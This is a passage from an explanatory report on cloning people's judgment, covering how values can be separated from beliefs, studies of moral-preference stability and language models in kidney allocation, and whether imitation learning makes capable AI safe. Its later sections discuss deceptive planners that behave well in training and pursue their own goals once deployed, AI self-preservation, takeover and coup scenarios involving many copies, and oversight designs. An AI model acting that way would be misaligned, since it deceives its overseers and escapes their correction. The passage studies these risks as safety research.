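Here v₁ is how much she cares about each extra year of life the treatment gives, and v₂ is how much she cares about treating younger patients for its own sake. The files show each patient's age, but she has to estimate the benefit herself. If she believes that the benefit falls by k years for every decade of age, a regression of her priority scores on age will find only the total effect:

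weight on each decade of age = −(v₁ × k + v₂)

Dr Reed cares only about benefit (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0) and believes that k is 3. Dr Shaw cares only about youth (v₁ = 0, v₂ = 3). Both put a weight of −3 on age and add one point for each year a patient has waited. The two doctors and their clones therefore rank all the patients in the same order.

Then a new treatment arrives that gives patients of every age 15 more years. A 30-year-old has waited two years and a 60-year-old six. Under the old treatment, both doctors would have put the 30-year-old ahead by 5 points (9 for age, minus 4 for waiting). Dr Shaw still does, but Dr Reed now puts the 60-year-old ahead by 4. Both clones favour the 30-year-old, so Dr Reed's clone is wrong, and no test on the old files could have revealed the problem.

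A weight can have the opposite sign from the value behind it. Dr Osei would like to favour older patients (v₂ = −2), but she also cares about benefit (v₁ = 1) and wrongly believes that benefit falls by 5 years per decade of age. Her weight on age is also −3. If she learned that the true figure was 3, her weight would shrink to −1.

Dhami and Mumpower call it "false agreement" when people with different policies reach similar judgments because the cues are highly correlated. Dr Reed and Dr Shaw are in a similar position, since youth and benefit were correlated until the new treatment broke the correlation.

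Economists try to infer people's preferences for the same reason that someone might want to know Dr Reed's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour couldn't directly show what a large cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish drivers' car purchases and trades to estimate their preferences, then calculated how drivers would respond to other tax rates. Machine learning researchers call inferring a person's goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, whereas cloning copies the behaviour without inferring goals.

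Researchers can't work out both what people want and what they believe from their choices alone. According to Rawat and Rust, they therefore assume either that they know the person's goal, as with a tennis player who serves to win points, or that the person's beliefs are accurate. The second assumption would make Dr Osei, who would like to favour older patients, look like Dr Reed, who cares only about benefit.

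### Separating facts from values in Denver

In their study of police bullets in Denver, Hammond and Adelman tried to avoid this confusion by asking different people for the facts and the values. The police chief wanted hollow-point bullets because the standard round-nosed ones didn't reliably keep a person who was hit from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. According to Dawes, Hammond and Adelman saw that the policymakers and the ballistics experts were doing each other's jobs poorly.

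Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers only what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and the ballistics experts only how each bullet performed on those points. The ratings showed that a bullet that is better at stopping people doesn't necessarily injure them more severely. Stopping effectiveness depends mainly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury depends mainly on how deeply the bullet penetrates. Part of the apparent conflict of values was therefore a mistake about ballistics. The bullet the city adopted was better than the old one on all three measures, so anyone who cared about those measures could prefer it, however they weighted them.

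The study is weaker evidence that researchers can measure values, because its result didn't use anyone's own weights. The policymakers chose the three measures, but Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

According to Dhami and Mumpower's summary, Adelman later drew a general rule from the study: policymakers should make the value judgments, technical experts should make the factual judgments, and a formula should combine them. This assumes that policymakers can list everything they care about in advance and that experts can keep their own values out of their ratings. The second is difficult because someone has to decide which injuries count as serious, and an expert with too few test results has to decide whether overstating a risk would be worse than understating it.

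We could apply the same method to one doctor by asking her to estimate each patient's benefit before she ranks them. Regressing her rankings on her estimates and on age would then let us estimate v₁ and v₂ separately, as long as patients of the same age differ in expected benefit. Her estimates could be biased, though. A doctor who is reluctant to treat older patients may persuade herself that treatment wouldn't help them much.

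### Why behaviour can't reveal goals by itself

New cases can at least distinguish Dr Reed from Dr Shaw. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that would remain even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who wrote *Judgmental Bootstrapping*.)

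We can model a person as having two parts. The *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the person's goals. The *planner*, p, turns those goals into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, p(R). An observer knows the policy and wants to work out p and R.

The policy doesn't rule out any goals, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the person's policy anyway. Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, would still leave some absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates p and R. Any such program can also generate the policy, with one extra step to apply p to R, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, and several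 absurd ones are almost as simple as it is. One is that the person has no goals and just follows her policy. Another is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

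Even if we found the sensible explanation, we could get an equally simple one by reversing all the goals and also reversing the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The sensible explanation is that Dr Reed wants her patients to live longer and is good at choosing whom to treat. No ranking she could give would distinguish this from the reversed explanation, that she wants them to die sooner and is so incompetent that she keeps helping them.

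Nobody would take the second explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because of our existing assumptions about people's goals and competence, which they call *normative assumptions*. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so we must share many of these assumptions. A clone's developer therefore has to add normative assumptions too. The practical question is how much the answer depends on which ones the developer chooses.

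### Three ways to get at the goals

One option is to assume that people are roughly rational. This usually means that they choose better options more often, with probabilities given by the same kind of formula that reward models use. The assumption rules out the reversed Dr Reed, who would always choose the worst option for her goals. But it treats mistakes as random, so we would misread Dr Osei, who makes the same mistake about every older patient. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred goals become wrong. It adds that a simple model is unlikely to fully capture how people's preferences produce their behaviour.

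A developer can make the assumption more realistic by studying the person's mistakes on tasks where her goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Similarly, we could ask the three doctors to predict how long past patients lived, and compare their predictions with the records. This would expose Dr Osei's mistake if she relies on the same beliefs when she ranks patients.

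Another option is to ask people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this can settle the matter, because people's views of their own values and rationality are unstable. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Answering a question is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to answers too. For example, the reversed Dr Reed might be trying to lie about her goals and failing.

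These are good reasons not to treat a person's explanation as final, but it is still useful. To use it, we only have to assume that Dr Reed usually tries to tell the truth and usually succeeds, which is a much weaker assumption than that all her decisions are rational. It is also enough to ask her whether she would still put the younger patient first if both would gain 15 years, so she doesn't need to state precise weights.

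The remaining option is to change what the person believes and see whether her choices change. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, so the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. These goals are opposites, but both explain the call. If we showed her that Bob had the weaker hand, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win.

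We could write the expected benefit on each patient's file and vary it independently of age. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old would both gain 15 years and have waited equally long, Dr Reed should give them the same priority, while Dr Shaw should put the 30-year-old 9 points ahead. This is the best of the three methods because it doesn't rely on the doctors' descriptions of themselves, but it requires them to believe the figures. If Dr Reed suspects that the figures are too optimistic for older patients and privately subtracts a year for each decade of age, she will seem to care about youth itself.

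Even a well-measured v₂ may not be a basic value. Dr Shaw might favour the young because they have lived fewer years, or because they tend to have small children. Only the second reason would lead her to give a childless 30-year-old less priority than a 30-year-old with small children. We can keep dividing a weight this way as long as we can think of cases that separate the possible reasons.

### The same patients, ten times

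So far, this report has treated doctors' values as fixed but hard to find. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's moral choices are stable enough to support that assumption. They asked members of the public which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The second, larger study included 52 people who had each made at least 300 choices.

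For three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone chose the same patient, and individuals rarely changed their answers. The other three pairs divided people. On these, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time on average. Some never did, while others split their answers almost evenly between the two patients. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

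Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score the patients. People answered inconsistently more often when the two patients in a pair had similar scores.

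Someone with fixed weights and some random variation would also switch most often on close pairs, so the switching doesn't mean that people's weights were changing. Under the formula that reward models use, when two patients' totals differ by about 1.8, a person chooses the patient with the higher total 86 percent of the time. Participants were about that consistent on the pairs that divided them.

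Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the average agreement was:

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.6% |

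Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But they compared participants with a simulated person who followed a rule without error, and random errors alone would make models fitted to 60 choices agree less with each other. A better comparison would be a simulated person with fixed weights who is as inconsistent as the participants.

The table also doesn't fairly test whether people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, as it seems to show. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. With so much less data, the models of one person would disagree more often even if the person hadn't changed.

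In one pair, the participants' choices split 53 to 47, although individuals gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time. Most people therefore had a fairly firm opinion, and the nearly even split came mainly from disagreement between them. Someone who saw only the pooled choices might have concluded that everyone was undecided.

### Models that rarely flip a coin

People can also say they are undecided if they have the option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best models. When they had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, people went against the majority 17 percent of the time, while each model with a reported figure did so between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it for all kinds of pairs,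 but the models rarely chose it. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

On the pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' studies, the models made the same choices as people when people agreed with one another. When people were divided, most models often chose the patient whom fewer people had chosen. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to how much a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

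Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 choices from each person for training and ten for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent accuracy when it had to pick a patient, and from 45 to 66 percent when it could also flip a coin. Simple models trained only on the same choices did about as well.

Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but they predicted poorly when a person would be undecided. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were on cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

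The models had little chance of learning when a person would flip a coin. Their training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model couldn't tell a decisive person from a hesitant one. If everyone flipped a coin on a random quarter of the pairs, a model that also flipped on a random quarter would miss 75 percent of people's flips, and 75 percent of its own would be on pairs where the person made a choice. A clone of one doctor could do better because it would learn from her own hesitation. But when Dickerson and colleagues gave models a few examples of one person's choices, the models still couldn't reproduce that person's preferences.

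### Noise to remove or doubt to keep

Without a record of who should have received the kidney, residual agreement, C, can't show whether a doctor's departures from her equation are insights or errors. Dhami and Mumpower describe Hammond's distinction between *correspondence*, whether judgments match the facts, and *coherence*, whether they are consistent with one another. Moral judgments can often be checked only for coherence, and a clone that always applies the same weights will seem perfectly coherent even if the weights are terrible.

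There are still good moral reasons to remove inconsistency. A patient shouldn't lose a kidney because of the doctor's mood that day. Inconsistency can also make people with the same values appear to disagree. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments by Berndt Brehmer in which two people with conflicting policies had to agree on a series of judgments. Their policies became more alike, but each person applied the new policy less consistently, and this caused more of their continuing disagreement than the remaining differences in policy did.

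But removing inconsistency can also turn a slight preference into a strict rule. Suppose a doctor faces the same close choice 100 times and picks the patient with more dependents 60 times and the patient who has waited longer 40 times. A clone that always gives her most common answer will never choose the patient who has waited longer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who switches like this may be indifferent between the options, so her values could still be stable. Even then, the choice matters to the patients, and a coin toss would give each of them a chance.

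The doctor may also be torn between two obligations rather than indifferent. If she is indifferent, she should be happy to toss a coin, but if she is torn, she may find a coin toss as unsatisfactory as the clone's answer and may want to talk to a colleague or learn more about the patients. Her choices would look the same in both cases, so the simplest way to tell which she is would be to show her that she has answered the same question in two ways. If she says one answer was a slip, the clone should ignore that answer. If she still can't decide and doesn't want to leave it to chance, the clone should return such cases to her.

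More data won't remove the need to ask the person. Boerstler and colleagues note that close cases are the most useful for learning where a person draws the line, but people are also least consistent on them. A researcher would need a doctor to answer the same question nearly 200 times, without remembering her earlier answers, to tell whether she leans 60 to 40 or is evenly split.

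## Would an AI that clones a trusted person be safe to rely on?

Some AI safety researchers hope that imitation could make even very capable AI safe. They reason that if we trust a person, we should be able to trust a system that does only what she would do. Such a system can fail in all the ways a clone of the admissions officer can, and in others that arise only when a clone can plan, act and run in many copies.

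### What no person has ever done

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training an imitator works by removing such differences. They contrast this with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, even by methods no person would use.

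The point about control is weaker than it looks. Perhaps nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, but a clone might be able to, since it might think faster than a person or run in thousands of copies. No clone's training would come close to covering what a person would do with that much power. The point about extinction doesn't depend on ability, so the argument rests mostly on it. But it doesn't rule out tyranny, which some people have chosen when they had the chance, or ordinary bad decisions.

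The argument also applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), current general-purpose AI is trained both to predict text and to give answers that people like. The paper lists imitation of people as one of two main ways an AI could acquire dangerous goals, including self-preservation. People want to stay alive, so an accurate copy of a person might too.

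### Planners hidden inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. In most of them, the concern is that some part of a good imitator would have to plan and could take over.

To predict a person well, a system may have to choose what to think about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2008 that the part making those choices would seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation behind the next prediction, and the simplest account of their effects includes nothing else. Their reply is convincing for a clone trained on a fixed set of files, but less so if the clone's outputs change the cases it later learns from, because those cases contain effects on the world.

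In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree but point out that a simulated plan does nothing by itself. If the system works out which emails someone would send to get computers made, no computers get made unless the emails are sent. They are right, but people will often want to send the emails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve something and telling it what happened.

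Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described a network containing a planner with its own goal. The planner performs well in training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples come from reinforcement learning, and give two reasons why an imitator is unlikely to work this way. First, the planner would have to believe that it is inside a computer on Earth and that its later outputs will matter, but predicting people requires neither belief. Second, the planner's only useful job during training is to let the imitating part of the network answer. They argue that this takes no planning, so training should gradually repurpose the planner's parameters.

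The point about beliefs is doubtful for language models, since their training data includes a great deal about how developers train them. The point about training is stronger, but Cohen and Hutter predict what training will do without testing it. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a stranger failure, which he considers possible but not likely. A predictor that gives weight to many explanations of its data might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might want to influence, so an explanation that specifies our world directly is simpler. Nobody can calculate the complexity of either explanation,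 but the beings seem to add complexity without explaining anything more.

The remaining objection, about a takeover plot, comes from a story by Gwern Branwen in which a text imitator concludes that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one wouldn't produce a working plan. But human authors know how to delete files and write fraudulent emails. A model trained on many authors could also combine what they know, as the model in Abreu and colleagues' simulations did.

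### A planner without the person's limits

The sixth objection is harder to dismiss. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a good imitator will probably learn to plan too, but not in exactly the same way. It might not learn that the person plans only so far ahead, or that she stops seeking more once she has enough.

Suppose a charity's fundraiser tries to raise $1 million a year and would stop if she got there, but she has fallen short in every year on record. "Raise as much as possible" fits that record as well as "raise $1 million, then stop", and it is simpler. If the $1 million comes in by June one year, she will turn to other work, while her clone may keep asking for more.

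Cohen and Hutter reply that a capable imitator would learn how differently people and perfect planners behave, since even people who try very hard don't take over the world to make sure they succeed. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion he started, Cohen accepts that a good imitator would contain a planner, but expects "a weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" one, like a person. Krueger called this a very good argument, but still worried that a network might learn to plan before it learned the person's limits, because neural networks often seem to learn through "aha" moments.

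A network that only predicts recorded actions can do little harm during training. The danger is that developers stop training too early, or that the records contain no case in which the person's limit mattered, as in the fundraiser example. Cohen's reply rules out planners that would have behaved outrageously in the recorded cases, but not a planner that lacks a limit that made no difference in those cases. Krueger adds that such mistakes may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the clone to models that can't plan, though this would also make it worse at copying people who do.

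### When an exact copy is impossible

Both sides of that exchange assume that the clone could match the person if it learned enough. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers what happens when it can't. A person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, but the pile collapses the other 5 percent. A robot can stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

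We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so a robot that always stacks slowly never matches her, while one that always knocks the blocks over matches her 5 percent of the time. The robot that always fails is also closer to her by a standard measure of difference, the *KL divergence*. To calculate it, we divide the robot's probability of taking each action by the person's, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the robot's actions. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly.

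Cohen replies in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a clone will learn whatever human abilities it can, and that wanting it to succeed in some other way is "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). That is a fair point about usefulness, but the closest imitation can also be dangerous. Suppose a radiologist glances at a scan and writes a one-line diagnosis. Her clone can't see the pattern at a glance, but it could reach the right answer by measuring carefully. Since her reports contain no measurements, the closest imitation is a confident one-line diagnosis that is often wrong.

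Christiano concludes that nobody can promise a clone "won't do anything I wouldn't do". He suggests training the system to maximise either the person's inferred goals or a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Training it this way brings back the difficulty of inferring goals and the risk of over-optimisation.

### Copying bad judgment

A perfect copy of an unsafe person would also be unsafe. Participants in *Just Imitate Humans?* worry that people behave badly in extreme or unusual circumstances. They ask whether a clone that manages other clones might develop ambitions, or panic when it realises it isn't human. Cohen suggests asking what the real people would do in the same position, and doubts that copies of well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone.

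Matching a doctor's own judgment is a low bar for a clone that is supposed to replace her. If an epidemic leaves her with 200 patients and ten ventilators, she may judge badly, and a more accurate clone would copy her mistakes more closely. A clone trained on decisions she made when calmer might do better, since it doesn't get tired or frightened, but only if her usual policy suits the emergency. It would be safer for her to work out rules for such cases in advance with colleagues.

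### Joe today and Joe next month

People also change their minds as they learn. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that language models can imitate "Joe today", and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. In Byrnes's view, they can't imitate the way Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

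In his example, a program learns an Atari game from scratch by adjusting its parameters millions of times. Developers train a second network to imitate the program at every stage of its learning, then freeze that network's parameters. To keep improving as the program would, the frozen network would have to simulate millions of parameter changes while its own parameters stayed fixed.

Several commenters replied that a language model can write notes and read them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers train a model only on text from before linear algebra existed, then give it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it would fail at hard new problems however many notes it took, because each time it returned to them it would lack the concepts needed to understand them. One critic thought that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, especially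 with reinforcement learning. Another blamed the *transformer*, the design behind most language models, rather than imitation. A third pointed to methods that quickly update a model's parameters from a document, but Byrnes doesn't count those as the kind of learning he means. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and results from models that also learn by reinforcement can't show what imitation alone could achieve.

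An everyday clone may stop matching the person it copies as that person learns. The admissions officer sees some of her students thrive and others drop out, and may change her policy. A frozen clone that gets no information about those students can't make the same change. If its developers add another way of learning, Byrnes argues that the new learning is no longer imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety then no longer covers the clone.

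### Many copies of one judge

Suppose five universities each have their own admissions officer, and each officer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same clone, with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5, because the copies make the same mistakes and can be misled by the same essay.

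Using one copy to check another has the same weakness, because both tend to make the same errors. Averaging the judgments of Goldberg's 29 clinicians helped because their errors differed, but averaging 29 copies of one clinician's equation would change nothing. Raising the temperature would make copies of a language model disagree more often, but only by adding noise to the same policy.

Copies also weaken the argument from history, because a person who wants to seize power has to recruit others, many of whom will refuse, whereas copies of one person would probably all give the same answer. Cohen started *Just Imitate Humans?* by asking whether large numbers of fast human imitations could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He thinks operators could control the clones with incentives, and that only something very unlike a person would organise a rebellion against everyone's interests,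 but people have organised many coups. Cloning many different people would help, but not with the errors they all share.

The clones might also arrive too late, after a dangerous AI has been built. Another participant argues that imitating people accurately enough to be safe takes more data and computing power than building a dangerous AI. Cohen replies that an AI would need a good model of people to take over the world, so the dangerous system might not come much sooner.

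### Dividing the work

A university could let the clone work alone on routine cases where mistakes are easy to reverse. The evidence on accuracy gives little reason to object, but nobody would be there to notice an unusual fact that should change the decision.

It could also average the officer's score with the clone's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested such combinations in five business forecasting situations. The combined forecast always outperformed either the model or the manager alone, and its R² (the proportion of variation explained) averaged 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a 16 percent improvement. But the models were built from databases, not cloned from the managers, so each forecast could reflect information missing from the other.

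A clone learns only from its judge, so averaging the two should help much less. The lens model equation implies that an equal average of Goldberg's typical clinician and the clone would correlate about 0.32 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the clone alone. Averaging also weakens a veto. The grant reviewer gave the perpetual motion machine a 0, but averaging that with the clone's score would raise it to almost 1.9, a respectable score.

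Another option is to let the person step in when a case looks unusual. Economic forecasters do this when they adjust their models' predictions. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. The forecasters did better than the people who overrode the baseball rule, perhaps because economists often have news that isn't in their models.

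The clone can also decide when to ask the person it imitates. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a clone that keeps a set of plausible models of the person. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of those models gives. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 that the officer would admit an applicant. The lowest probability for admitting is 0.6, and the lowest for rejecting is 0.1. The clone therefore admits 60 percent of the time, rejects 10 percent of the time, and asks her the remaining 30 percent of the time. As she answers, the clone drops the models that fit badly and asks less often.

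Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. An AI clone of the agent began with about half a million possible models of the agent. It asked for help with an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, or about 4 percent, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

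They also proved that events the person would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the clone. The guarantee is very weak in practice. With this simulation's settings, it doesn't limit the clone's probability of causing an event unless the person's probability of causing it is zero or has more than a billion billion zeros after the decimal point. It also holds only if the person's true policy is among the models the clone considers. If the grant reviewer's clone considered only weighted sums, every model would give the perpetual motion machine a high score, and the clone would have no reason to ask.

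*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using the same cautious clone to restrain a system that maximises reward, by limiting how far the system's behaviour can stray from the clone's. An ordinary clone rules out little in unfamiliar situations, because it excludes only what the evidence shows the person would never do. The cautious clone excludes anything there is a chance she would never do, but she may have to keep answering questions, and in an extreme case the clone would permit nothing at all.

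The university will need new judgments from the officer to keep the clone up to date, whichever arrangement it chooses. In Ye and Benton's experiments, refitting restored a clone's agreement with its expert, though the agreement could collapse again. Refitting also passes on to the clone what the officer has learned since the last round, provided she still judges real cases and sees how they turn out. She should score the files before seeing the clone's scores, so that she doesn't start copying the clone.

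One participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests choosing at random which cases go to people. If the clone is wrong on 2 percent of files, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one mistake. If it is wrong on 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 10 percent, so the officer should also see every file outside the training range. Even then, refitting corrects a mistake only after the clone has made it. For an irreversible decision, such as who gets a kidney, a person has to approve the clone's answer before anyone acts on it.
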